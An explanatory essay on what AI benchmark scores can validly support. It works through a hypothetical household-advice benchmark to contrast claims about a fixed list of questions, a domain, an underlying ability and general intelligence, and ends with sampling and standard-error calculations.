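# Why AI benchmarks that select questions by domain need not claim to measure general intelligence

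## What can a benchmark score tell us?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI systems. The scoring rule, called a metric, reduces the graded answers to one number, most often the percentage correct. Many benchmarks take their items from one or more domains. A domain is a stated body of subject matter or tasks, such as tenancy law or fixing bugs in Python code. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods.

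### How benchmarks began

Benchmarking is older than machine learning. By the 1970s, as Raji and colleagues recount, the US government was running standard test programs on competing computers before deciding which to buy. AI took up the idea after researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or a few years and fallen far short. DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded much of the work, needed a way to tell whether anything was improving. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), it responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and a referee scores each entry on data held back from the entrants.

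Speech recognition and machine translation were among the first benchmark tasks. DARPA's speech programme led to TIMIT, an influential speech recognition benchmark. By then, researchers had long split data into training and test sets. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the new idea was to reuse the same datasets repeatedly as benchmarks.

A benchmark score needs little interpretation when the benchmark tests the task we want a system to do. If someone wants a machine that reads handwritten digits, counting how many it reads correctly measures more or less what she wants. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, worked like that until systems reached about 99.87% and their scores no longer separated the good ones from the better ones. Researchers call this saturation.

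In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a shift over the past decade in what people want scores to show, from clean targets such as digit recognition to vague ones such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness". By the mid-2020s, company heads were citing their MMLU results to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Presumably few shareholders care about the questions themselves. They take the score as evidence of something broader, and that could be any of several things.

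### One score, four claims

Suppose someone builds a benchmark for a household-advice assistant. They write 400 questions that such an assistant should answer well, 100 in each of four domains, and give them to two models. The table shows how many each model gets right.

| | Medicine labels | Food safety | Tenancy law | Income tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 300 of 400 (75%) |
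| Model B | 70 | 70 | 80 | 76 | 296 of 400 (74%) |

A reader could use Model A's 75% to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The list claim: Model A answered 75% of these 400 questions correctly.
2. The domain claim: Model A would also get about 75% right on other questions about medicine labels, food safety, tenancy law and income tax, mixed in the same proportions.
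3. The ability claim: the 75% reflects a trait of Model A that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at practical reasoning.
4. The general claim: the 75% reflects Model A's general intelligence, or its progress towards having it.

The figure is the same in all four, but the claims differ in how far they go beyond it. The further a claim goes, the more evidence it needs, and Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a way to work out how much. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can observe and measure directly, such as a system's accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract trait that an evaluator can only infer from indicators; their example is "mathematical reasoning". They then ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is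 about or something else. If it was something else, they ask whether the evaluator inferred the claim directly from that measurement or by way of a construct.

Suppose, to use their example, that a system does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Concluding that it can also do textbook linear algebra takes only a small extrapolation, since the two kinds of problem share techniques. The same result gives much weaker support to the far broader conclusion that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

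Sorted this way, the list and domain claims are about criteria, and the ability and general claims are about constructs. The step from the domain claim to the ability claim matters more than the other two steps, because anyone who doubts a list or domain claim can always check it by observation.

The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use, with each further interpretation needing its own evidence. The household benchmark's validity therefore has to be assessed separately for the list claim and for each of the other claims.

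### The list claim

This claim needs the least support, but the answer key still has to be right, and the grading has to check whatever the claim mentions. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) warns that grading often covers only a fraction of what a system produces, for example whether a script runs but not the state in which it leaves the computer. The score is then no evidence about the unchecked part. If the household grader checks that an answer gives the right dose and ignores whatever else the answer recommends, "correct" means only that the dose is right.

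A score also depends partly on luck, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A careful list claim therefore includes how many times the evaluator asked each question. Models can average the same score on two tasks but answer one less consistently. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its work on benchmark statistics, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. One task was solving word problems about small tables, and the other was judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' answers to a given question were fairly consistent across runs on the table problems but varied more on the logic problems.

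When a score is used as a description, there is little to dispute once the grading is sound and the evaluator has reported the conditions. Reynolds (2026), who names this use in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats the description's accuracy as largely a matter of calculation, sampling and scoring.

### The domain claim

The builder of the household benchmark wants to know how well an assistant will answer household questions beyond the 400 in the benchmark, because hardly anyone is interested in those 400 for their own sake.

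NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators commonly publish a single percentage without specifying which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different score. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If Model A answers four more questions correctly than Model B, it may or may not keep that lead on a new set of questions.

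Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions for generalizing from a benchmark's items to the wider population of items. The items must be independent of the models, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from the same population. And there must be enough of them for the sample average to come close to the population average.

The middle condition is the hard one to meet in practice, because nobody keeps a list of all possible tenancy questions to draw from. It concerns content validity, which is how well the items cover and represent the domain that the benchmark names. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual way to secure content validity, which is to define the universe of items and then sample from it systematically.

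A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure. The Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire for judging how severe a person's depression is, provides an example. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of its questions with the nine diagnostic criteria that psychiatrists used at the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two only partly, and it left out agitation. The household benchmark could have the same kind of gap. If all 100 tenancy questions concern deposits and none concerns eviction, a score of 60 out of 100 measures performance only on questions about deposits, however carefully the answers were graded.

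What a score can tell us also depends on how the model will be used. Salaudeen and colleagues assess GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They count its expert authorship as a strength but worry that it may leave out some topics. They also note that nobody can tell from GPQA alone whether a result would hold for other question formats, a property they call external validity. This matters for a household assistant because tenants usually ask questions without listing possible answers.

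All of this can go wrong, but people can discover when it does. Anyone who doubts the domain claim can write another hundred tenancy questions and test Model A on them.

People can sometimes use a benchmark score to draw conclusions beyond its domain without assuming that it measures a hidden trait. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that if olympiad scores reliably predict scores in college linear algebra, people may use them for that prediction even while psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the olympiad measures. The evidence for such a use is a demonstrated correlation between the score and the outcome of interest, which specialists call criterion validity.

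### The ability claim

We can't directly observe whether a score measures an ability such as "practical reasoning", because asking more questions only produces more answers that may or may not come from that ability. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of such a trait. Bean and colleagues give an everyday example of a score that lacks it. LinkedIn offers puzzle games and tells players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" based on how fast they finished.

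A benchmark can have good statistics and still lack construct validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable scores and clean results on every internal check. Its author had copied the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models were the ones that had trained on that site. The benchmark therefore measured memory for particular solutions, and adding more items from the same source would only have measured that memory more precisely.

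Showing that a benchmark measures a particular trait therefore requires other evidence. Convergent evidence shows that two tests meant to measure the same trait rank systems similarly. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that excel on one should tend to excel on the other. Discriminant evidence shows that scores track tests of different traits less closely. If mathematical reasoning is distinct from common sense, GSM8K should agree with MATH more than with a test of common sense. Structural evidence shows that, where a trait is supposed to have parts, the test's items group accordingly. Salaudeen and colleagues applied these criteria to the claim that GPQA measures reasoning, using the evidence in the original GPQA paper. They found the structure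 unclear and the convergent evidence missing, and they could not tell whether the benchmark measured reasoning or specialist knowledge and memorization.

The same difficulty would apply to Model A. Its scores in the 90s on medicine labels and food safety and in the 60s on law and tax are consistent with a middling skill at practical reasoning. They are at least as consistent with training data that included many package leaflets and few tax guides, and the 75% score doesn't show which explanation is right.

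A medical licensing exam that shows something about people's readiness to practise may not show the same about language models. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that these exams work the same way for models, pointing out that examiners refined them over decades by watching how human candidates performed. That seems right as a default. Even if exam marks correlate with bedside competence in people, researchers would have to establish that correlation again for models.

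Specialists also disagree about what construct validity is. On the causal view, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. On the argument-based view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt, an interpretation of a score is valid if the evidence and the stated assumptions together support it. On either view, a score alone is not enough to establish validity. Some benchmark builders do not infer an underlying trait from scores at all. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that its scores reflect observed performance and not underlying competence.

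### The general claim

The claim that a score measures general intelligence is an ability claim about the broadest trait of all, so it must meet every requirement above. It also needs evidence from outside the benchmark's domains, because general intelligence is supposed to show in almost any kind of task, including kinds the benchmark leaves out.

Reynolds argues that adding domains to a benchmark does not by itself show how far a system's ability extends beyond them. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general capability. It may instead do well only when the format is familiar, when the questions resemble its training data, or when the task is short and requires no tools. All these hypotheses predict the same passes and differ only in what they predict for tasks outside the set. Adding domains in the same format therefore does not distinguish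 between them. To do that, an evaluator has to vary the suspected conditions or sample directly from the new tasks that the claim is about. Reynolds does count correlation between scores in different domains as stronger evidence than the number of domains passed, though it still does not show that the capability is unlimited.

When a benchmark adds up its domain scores, five more correct answers on tax raise Model A's total by as much as five more on food safety. This doesn't show that the two gains reflect equal increases in intelligence.

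The claim that a benchmark measures general intelligence also lacks the theoretical support available for human intelligence tests. Psychologists interpreting those tests can draw on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, an account of how the trait relates to other traits and to things that anyone can observe. For the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests, such an account links general intelligence to narrower abilities such as working memory, and links those abilities to particular subtests such as arithmetic. Salaudeen and colleagues call an explicit network for AI constructs "a missing piece".

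Establishing the weaker claims does not establish the strongest one either. Reynolds gives an example from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The tools did retrieve real documents, as designed, but the vendors needed separate evidence that this made the answers reliable.

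The builder of the household benchmark started instead from her view of what a household assistant ought to get right, and wrote 400 questions based on it. Grading the answers lets her make the list claim, and choosing the questions carefully may let her make the domain claim. Must someone who builds a benchmark this way also make the fourth claim?

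## Why can a benchmark be a list of chosen questions with no theory of intelligence?

The household builder need not make it. She can stop at the list claim, or go as far as the domain claim, and never mention intelligence. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A test needs construct validation only if someone reads its score as a measure of an attribute that has no operational definition, which is a definition by the procedure for measuring it.
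2. Someone who reports a score as the share of certain questions that a model answered correctly is not reading it that way.
3. People can choose those questions because an AI should answer them well, whether or not the answers all depend on one ability.
4. A score on questions chosen for that reason can be worth having.

If all four are true, someone can build a useful benchmark and describe it truthfully without a theory of intelligence. Most of the objections are about how people choose the questions and whether the score is useful.

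### When a test needs a theory

The first premise comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who in the early 1950s helped a committee of the American Psychological Association decide what evidence psychologists should gather before publishing a test. They wanted evidence that a score reflects the trait being tested when nothing observable defines that trait, as with "latent hostility" in personality tests. They did not ask for this evidence when testers accept an observable criterion, or a stated body of content, as defining what they want to measure.

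"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an example. Suppose scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who reports only the correlation and how she obtained it hasn't interpreted it, so she would hardly understand a colleague who asked whether there was another interpretation. The question makes sense once she claims that the test measures "anxiety proneness". The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case threatening the students with a loss of money should produce a different result. She now has to rule out that alternative, even though the correlation is still 0.50.

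"Model A answered 60 of these 100 tenancy questions correctly" is an observation, like the bare correlation, while "Model A is weak at legal reasoning" is an interpretation, like the remark about anxiety.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for any additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. In a list claim, the conclusion repeats the scores, so A can be empty if the grading was sound. In a domain claim, A contains conditions about how the builder obtained her questions and how many she has. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat domain claims as a statistical estimation problem that needs little measurement theory. An ability claim also needs an account of the ability.

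Cronbach and Meehl do, however, think it desirable for almost any test to find out which traits account for people's scores. One of their examples is a mathematics test on which students often go wrong because they misread the questions. Anyone who knew that would interpret a low score differently, and the same would be true of a model that fails tenancy questions because it loses track of long ones. A benchmark is better if its builder can explain the scores, but she can still describe it truthfully without an explanation if she says only what the model got right.

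The names of the domains pose a more serious difficulty. Cronbach and Meehl allow that someone who simply lists a group of tests uses no construct. But they add that anyone who summarizes what the tests have in common is guessing, because the summary implies that new tests of the same description will behave like the old ones. A domain name such as "tenancy law" is a summary of this kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a similar distinction from the AI literature, between a task described in general terms, such as "language translation", and one instance of it, such as a set of English texts with German translations.

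The argument holds fully only for the list of 400 questions without headings. Once the builder sorts them under four headings, she is guessing that the questions under each heading belong together. This seems a small assumption, because it is about questions that anyone can write and ask, and it does not commit her to a hidden trait.

A builder who claims only that her benchmark is a list of questions also has to keep to that claim everywhere. According to Cronbach and Meehl, whether a test raises questions of construct validity depends on everything its users assert about it. They end their paper by complaining about testers who rely on constructs in practice but talk as though they only report operations. If the builder describes her benchmark as a list of questions in the methods section but names it HouseholdReasoning-400, she has claimed in the title that it measures reasoning ability.

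### Tests of what someone can do

Teachers and examiners have long used scores that describe what a person did, without ranking anyone or naming a trait. Rowley and Macpherson, in *Criterion-referenced Measurement*, introduce the idea with a story about a dog that keeps jumping over the back fence. Its owner needs to know how high to build a new one, so he takes the dog to a testing agency. The agency puts it through a series of jumps and processes the results along with those of thousands of other dogs. The owner needs to know how high his dog can jump, and he could not work that out from learning that it jumps better than 80% of dogs.

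A score that ranks test-takers against each other is norm-referenced. The psychologist Robert Glaser used the term "criterion-referenced" for a score that shows what a test-taker can do. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces the term to a 1962 chapter by Glaser and David Klaus. In a better-known 1963 article, which Glass quotes, Glaser described achievement as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance. A criterion-referenced score places a student on that continuum by providing "explicit information as to what the individual can or cannot do", regardless of how other students did. Glass reads this as a reaction against scores that gave only a student's relative standing on vaguely known dimensions that testers assumed lay behind the test.

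Later writers made the definition stricter. Glass quotes a 1971 definition of a pure criterion-referenced test as a sample of tasks from a well-defined population, with a score that estimates the proportion of that population the student can do. This is the same domain claim that people needed for language models about fifty years later.

Nobody expects a driving examiner to have a theory of driving intelligence. The examiner watches a candidate pull out, cross a junction and park, and judges what the candidate does, regardless of how other candidates drove.

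But the driving test also has a pass mark, and pass marks caused confusion about what "criterion" meant. In 1969 James Popham and T. R. Husek defined criterion-referenced measures as those that ascertain someone's status "with respect to some criterion, i.e., performance standard". Glass thinks phrases like this led people to forget the behaviour Glaser had meant and to take "criterion" for the cut-off between passing and failing. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds both ideas in Glaser's own article and says later writers emphasized them to different degrees. The confusion lasted, and in 2014, fifty years after Glaser's article, the American educators' association ASCD published *Criterion-Referenced Measurement: Half a Century Wasted?*

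The two ideas need different defences, and pass marks are much harder to defend. Glass reports that seventh-grade pupils in New Jersey averaged 86% on addition problems set out vertically and 46% on those set out horizontally. With a pass mark of 70%, the average pupil would pass the vertical test and fail the horizontal one. Glass concludes that experts can only set such marks arbitrarily.

Someone who builds a benchmark of household questions can report that Model A answered 60 of 100 tenancy questions correctly and let others decide whether that is good enough for their purposes. If the builder calls the model "competent in tenancy law", she has set a pass mark and will have to defend it.

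Professional licensing exams fit the argument less well than driving tests do. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the behaviour in a work-sample test may be an end in itself. They contrast this with the case of an employer who tests applicants with blocks. He doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about. A driving test is mostly a work sample, while a written medical exam is more like the block test, because doctors aren't hired to answer multiple-choice questions.

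Alaa and colleagues observe that a model's high score on such an exam suggests general clinical skill even if nobody says so. They want each medical benchmark to come with explicit claims and hospitals to check those claims against real patient data. That seems right for a benchmark made from exam questions, because the questions are of interest mainly as a sign of clinical skill.

If people ask their assistant the questions on a benchmark, then answering them is the assistant's job. The household benchmark is therefore closer to the driving test, provided that its questions resemble the ones households ask. If the builder had copied them from a law school's exams, Alaa and colleagues' objection would apply to her benchmark too.

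### A total whose parts share no cause

When a benchmark's builder adds up the answers, the total need not measure any single thing, even though a score of 75% looks as if it does.

The Apgar score, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed in 1953, gives a newborn baby zero, one or two points for each of five signs: breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. Doctors and midwives add up the points to get a score out of ten. *Should indicators be correlated?* (Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt, 2022) uses it as a typical example of what social scientists call a formative index, a total defined by the parts someone chose to include, which need not have a common cause.

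In a reflective measure, by contrast, the items are supposed to be effects of one underlying trait, as when a person's general intelligence affects how well she does on tests of reasoning, knowledge and working memory. If they are, their scores should rise and fall together, and an item that doesn't follow the rest probably measures something else. But Blotenberg and colleagues write that the Apgar score is equally useful whether or not its five components are correlated. A midwife wants to know whether a baby is breathing even if its heart is beating strongly, so she would not drop breathing from the score because it correlated poorly with heart rate.

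The household benchmark is easier to understand as a formative index. Model A is 20 points ahead of Model B on medicine labels and food safety, and 20 points behind on tenancy law. This pattern would need explaining if one trait were supposed to produce all the scores, but a formative index can be built without assuming that a model good at one of these subjects will be good at the others. Benchmark scores do tend to rise and fall together across many models, but that is a fact about the models and doesn't change what this total is made of.

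A builder who treats the total as an index should choose questions that cover everything relevant to its stated topic. Developers of reflective measures often discard items that correlate poorly with the rest, but doing this to an index can remove important items. Blotenberg and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire about quality of life with asthma, whose developers selected items once by asking patients what mattered to them and once by statistical properties. The two methods agreed on 20 items, but selecting by statistics alone would have excluded several that mattered a great deal to patients. Blotenberg and colleagues recommend involving the people concerned in deciding what an index should cover.

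The choice of questions also affects which comparisons are fair. Until 2021, the US government's star ratings compared hospitals on different numbers and kinds of measures, and the more measures a hospital reported, the less likely it was to get five stars. If every measure had reflected the same underlying quality, it would not have mattered much which ones a hospital reported, but they didn't, so the ratings put some hospitals at a disadvantage. Similarly, it would be unfair to compare Model A's 75% with the score of a third model that had answered only the questions on medicine labels and food safety.

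A benchmark builder who doesn't claim that her questions measure a common ability can't use the scores to predict how a model will do in a subject she left out. Blotenberg and colleagues warn against using the measured parts of a hospital's work to judge the unmeasured parts, because that inference assumes a common cause. A hospital may take special care over the conditions that inspectors track. By the same reasoning, a score of 90% on questions about medicine labels is no evidence about first aid.

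An index can also be hard to interpret. *Quality Indicators for Continuous Monitoring to Improve Maternal and Infant Health* describes a panel of specialists who discussed using the Apgar score to judge the quality of maternity care. They first proposed looking for scores above 9 five minutes after birth, but found this too strict and settled on scores above 7 for babies born at 37 weeks or later. They did not consider the indicator relevant to babies born before 32 weeks, because immaturity can lower the score of a premature baby who is relatively healthy. A benchmark total can also be misleadingly low, for example when a model gives the right advice in a format that the grader doesn't accept.

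Formative measurement is also controversial. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* reports that most authors on the subject now reject it, with a few exceptions. A 2026 review, *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, finds that specialists still disagree about what such totals are and how to judge them, but agree that researchers should decide what a total means before they calculate anything.

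*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* explains the critics' objections. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and occupational prestige, with no obvious rule for how much each should count. A researcher who chooses the weights that best predict life expectancy may get a quite different total from one who chooses the weights that best predict happiness, though both will call the result socioeconomic status. The parts may also have different effects. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that affect heart disease differently, so a doctor who knows only that a treatment raises the total can't predict its effect on heart disease.

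These are good objections to treating a total as a thing in its own right, with causes and effects. They would apply to the household builder if she called her total "household competence" and said that raising it makes families safer, even though five more correct answers about income tax and five more about medicine labels do very different things for a family. The objections don't apply to a count. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* sets aside totals such as population change, which combines births, deaths and migration. All three are numbers of people, so there is no reason to weight a death more than a birth. "300 of 400 correct" is a total of that kind, as long as the builder claims nothing more for it. The cholesterol example gives her a good reason to publish the four domain scores next to the total, because totals of 75% and 74% make two very different assistants look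 almost the same.

The usual mistake is to treat an index as a measure of a trait. *Indexing vs. Measuring* reports that specialists make this mistake when they interpret indexes as if they were hidden variables. One such index is the Functional Independence Measure, a rehabilitation scale that covers activities such as climbing stairs. Readers of AI benchmarks are probably no less likely to make the same mistake.

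### What "should" means

A benchmark can be a list of questions that its builder thinks an AI should answer well, where "should" expresses a demand rather than a prediction. For example, the builder might include a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol because someone who gets the wrong answer may take too much and damage their liver. To defend this choice, the builder needs to know something about medicines and about what people ask at home, but doesn't need a theory of intelligence.

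Someone building a benchmark of household questions can choose them by what a family needs to know, without a view of what intelligence is. Suppose models can answer her paracetamol question by repeating a sentence from the package leaflet. Someone designing an intelligence test would drop the question because answering it takes no thought, but the household builder would keep it because a family still needs the right dose. The objection that choosing questions requires a view of intelligence does hold against a builder who picks puzzles because they seem to require thinking, even if she describes her list as a plain set of puzzles.

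Benchmark builders often remove questions that every model already answers correctly, because these no longer help to tell the models apart. The remaining questions are selected partly for importance and partly for difficulty. A score of 75% on them therefore understates how many of the important questions the model can answer, and the builders should disclose this.

Another objection is that the choice of questions hides value judgements. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) develops this objection by comparing AI benchmarks with IQ tests. An IQ test may contain up to 15 different tasks, such as vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits, and somebody had to decide that these were the abilities that count. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify children with learning difficulties. Blili-Hamelin and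 Hancox-Li think a practical purpose like this partly determines which abilities people take a test to measure.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates. For example, calling someone "open-minded" describes how she responds to evidence and praises her for it. Some psychologists have tried to remove the evaluation from "intelligence" by defining it as whatever a set of mental tests statistically have in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that this leaves the narrower abilities undefined, and that researchers can't use statistics to determine which abilities are significant. They conclude that a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable, and that benchmark builders should think about their values and document them.

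The builder of the household benchmark also chose tenancy law over childcare, and nothing about language models required her to, but she made the choice in a form that other people can dispute. If she writes that she left out childcare because she thought legal trouble was more common, a parent can disagree and perhaps show her some figures. If she writes only that Model A is more intelligent than Model B, the parent may not notice that childcare was left out. Because "intelligent" is praise as well as description, readers can easily mistake an opinion about which tasks are worth doing for a discovery about a machine.

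Recording such judgements doesn't settle whether they are right. Glass describes a 1970s attempt connected with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils. For each test question, nine judges said what percentage of pupils nationally would have to answer correctly to satisfy them. They made more than 5,000 judgements in three days. They wanted more than 80% for about half the questions, and the pupils generally fell short of what the judges wanted. Glass asks whether the gap was evidence of bad schools or of hopeful judges. The figures can't settle this, but people can argue about it only because the judges recorded their expectations separately from the results.

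In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) make a stronger version of the objection about values, one that documentation cannot answer. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and about Western places. They argue that a benchmark marketed as a test of facts about the world is misleading if most of its facts are relevant mainly to the West. A more accurate name would fix that. If the household builder renames her third domain "English tenancy law", a tenant in Lagos at least knows not to rely on the score, but still has no benchmark for their own questions.

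Branford and Kraft also worry that a popular benchmark influences what developers build, because developers want high scores. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on one automated service to decide which outputs are toxic. It became an accepted standard for toxicity despite many known limitations. If the household benchmark became a standard in the same way, developers might work on tax and neglect childcare, even if its author had explained her choice candidly. This limits the argument, because a benchmark can be truthful about what it contains and still be unfair to the people whose questions it omits. That unfairness matters more as the benchmark becomes more popular.

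### Whether a plain list is any use

A benchmark could consist of 200 questions about its builder's favourite football club and 200 about knots she learned as a child. Her paper could be completely accurate and make no claim about intelligence, but almost nobody would have a reason to read it.

An arbitrary list of questions is useless even if its label is truthful, so a benchmark also needs a reason for including the questions it does. Claiming to measure intelligence doesn't supply that reason, since Raji and colleagues criticize arbitrary choices in benchmarks with much grander names.

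The builder of a household benchmark could justify her choice of questions in several ways. She could include whatever households ask most often, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of the goods that most people spend the most on. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* observes that the details of such a basket are always controversial but the principle behind it is clear enough. Or she could choose questions according to how much they matter to a single outcome. The same paper recommends this for totals that combine different kinds of things, following evolutionary biology, where an animal's traits might be weighted by how well each predicts survival. For a household benchmark the outcome might be harm avoided, which would favour questions where a wrong answer leads to injury or the loss of a home. The two principles would produce different lists, but neither list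 would be arbitrary, because a critic could use the principle behind it to show that a particular question doesn't belong.

A list with no claim beyond itself can still inform people, so the last objection, that it tells nobody anything, is false if taken literally. Anyone whose own question is on the list can look up how the model answered it. A list can also refute a company's claim about its model. If the company advertises that Model A "gets tenancy law right", 40 wrong answers out of 100 are enough to show that it doesn't, without any theory of legal ability.

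The objection is stronger against good scores than against bad ones, because most people's questions will not be on any list. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about counsellors. A psychologist who has measured how a test relates to sweaty palms can use it to predict them without mentioning any trait. But a counsellor more often has to predict what someone will do in a situation that nobody has studied, and they argue that this requires fairly general constructs. People who use an AI assistant for whatever comes up that day often have the same problem.

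Suppose Model B answers 80% of a benchmark's 100 tenancy questions correctly. A tenant asks it for help because her landlord changed the locks while she was in hospital, and none of the 100 questions mentions hospitals or locks. If the questions are a fair sample of those that tenants ask, the score can still help her decide whether to trust the model's answer, without any claim about intelligence.

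## How far does a score on chosen questions extend to the rest of a domain?

A score extends to the rest of a domain only if the questions are a fair sample of that domain. To draw such a sample, the benchmark's builder needs a written definition of the domain, a procedure for choosing questions from it, coverage of its main topics, and enough questions.

### Choosing questions from a domain

A domain is defined well enough when two people, working separately, agree on whether a question belongs to it. "Tenancy law" is too vague. "What people renting a home from a private landlord in England ask about their tenancy" is clearer, because it includes questions about changed locks and excludes questions about mortgages and shop leases.

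Ideally, a benchmark builder would draw at random from a record of questions people have asked in the domain. Suppose a tenants' advice line gives her an anonymous log of last year's calls. If she has a computer pick 100 of them at random, her sample will resemble the log, apart from chance differences. It may not resemble what tenants ask an AI assistant, since people may phone an advice line only when things have already gone badly wrong.

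Random choice can also miss whole topics. A topic that makes up 1% of the calls has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 random ones. If the builder thinks lockouts matter however rare they are, she should sort the log by topic and draw some calls from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Lockouts will then make up a larger share of the questions than of the calls, so she has to correct for that when she adds up the scores.

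A written definition of a domain can be incomplete. The US Department of Labor maintains O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and AI researchers often use it to define domains of work. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers to build task lists for six occupations. They found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, so even a perfect sample of those occupations from the database would have missed them.

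### How much of a score is chance

The standard error measures how far a fair sample's score typically falls from the score on the whole domain. For a share of correct answers p on n independent questions, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Model A got 75% of 400 questions right, so its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. Model B's is also about 2.2. About 95% of the time, the score on the whole domain will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the sample's score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

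This formula treats the 400 questions as one pool, but the builder fixed the number in each domain at 100. A second version takes the domains one at a time. If domain h has weight Wₕ in the total, and the model got a share pₕ of its nₕ questions right, then

SE = √( Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

With a weight of one quarter for each domain, this gives 2.0 points for Model A and 2.2 for Model B. Model A's figure falls slightly because the sample can no longer by chance include too many questions from its strong subjects.

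The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 3 points here. Model A leads by 1 point, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to +7. The scores are therefore compatible with Model B being several points better on the four domains as a whole, so the lead is not a good reason to buy Model A.

Because both models answered the same questions, the gap between them can be estimated more precisely. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If both models tend to miss the same questions, much of the chance variation from the choice of questions cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results within each domain, the standard error of the gap would fall from 3 points to about 2.2, which is still large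 enough that a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

A builder can use the same mathematics to decide how many questions to write. In Miller's example, an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Under his assumptions about how much the models agree, this takes 969 questions. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a 1-point gap would take nine times as many, or about 8,700.

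Asking each question several times also helps, but only up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, two models are compared on a benchmark of 198 questions, and asking both models each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition averages out the inconsistency in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 198 questions happened to be picked.

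All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but builders often write them in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands one passage may fail every question about it. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled. The household builder would have the same problem if her 100 tenancy questions were based on 25 stories, with four questions about each. In the worst case, where a model gets all four right or all four wrong, her 100 questions are only as informative as 25 independent ones, and the standard error on Model A's tenancy score doubles from about 5 points to about 10.

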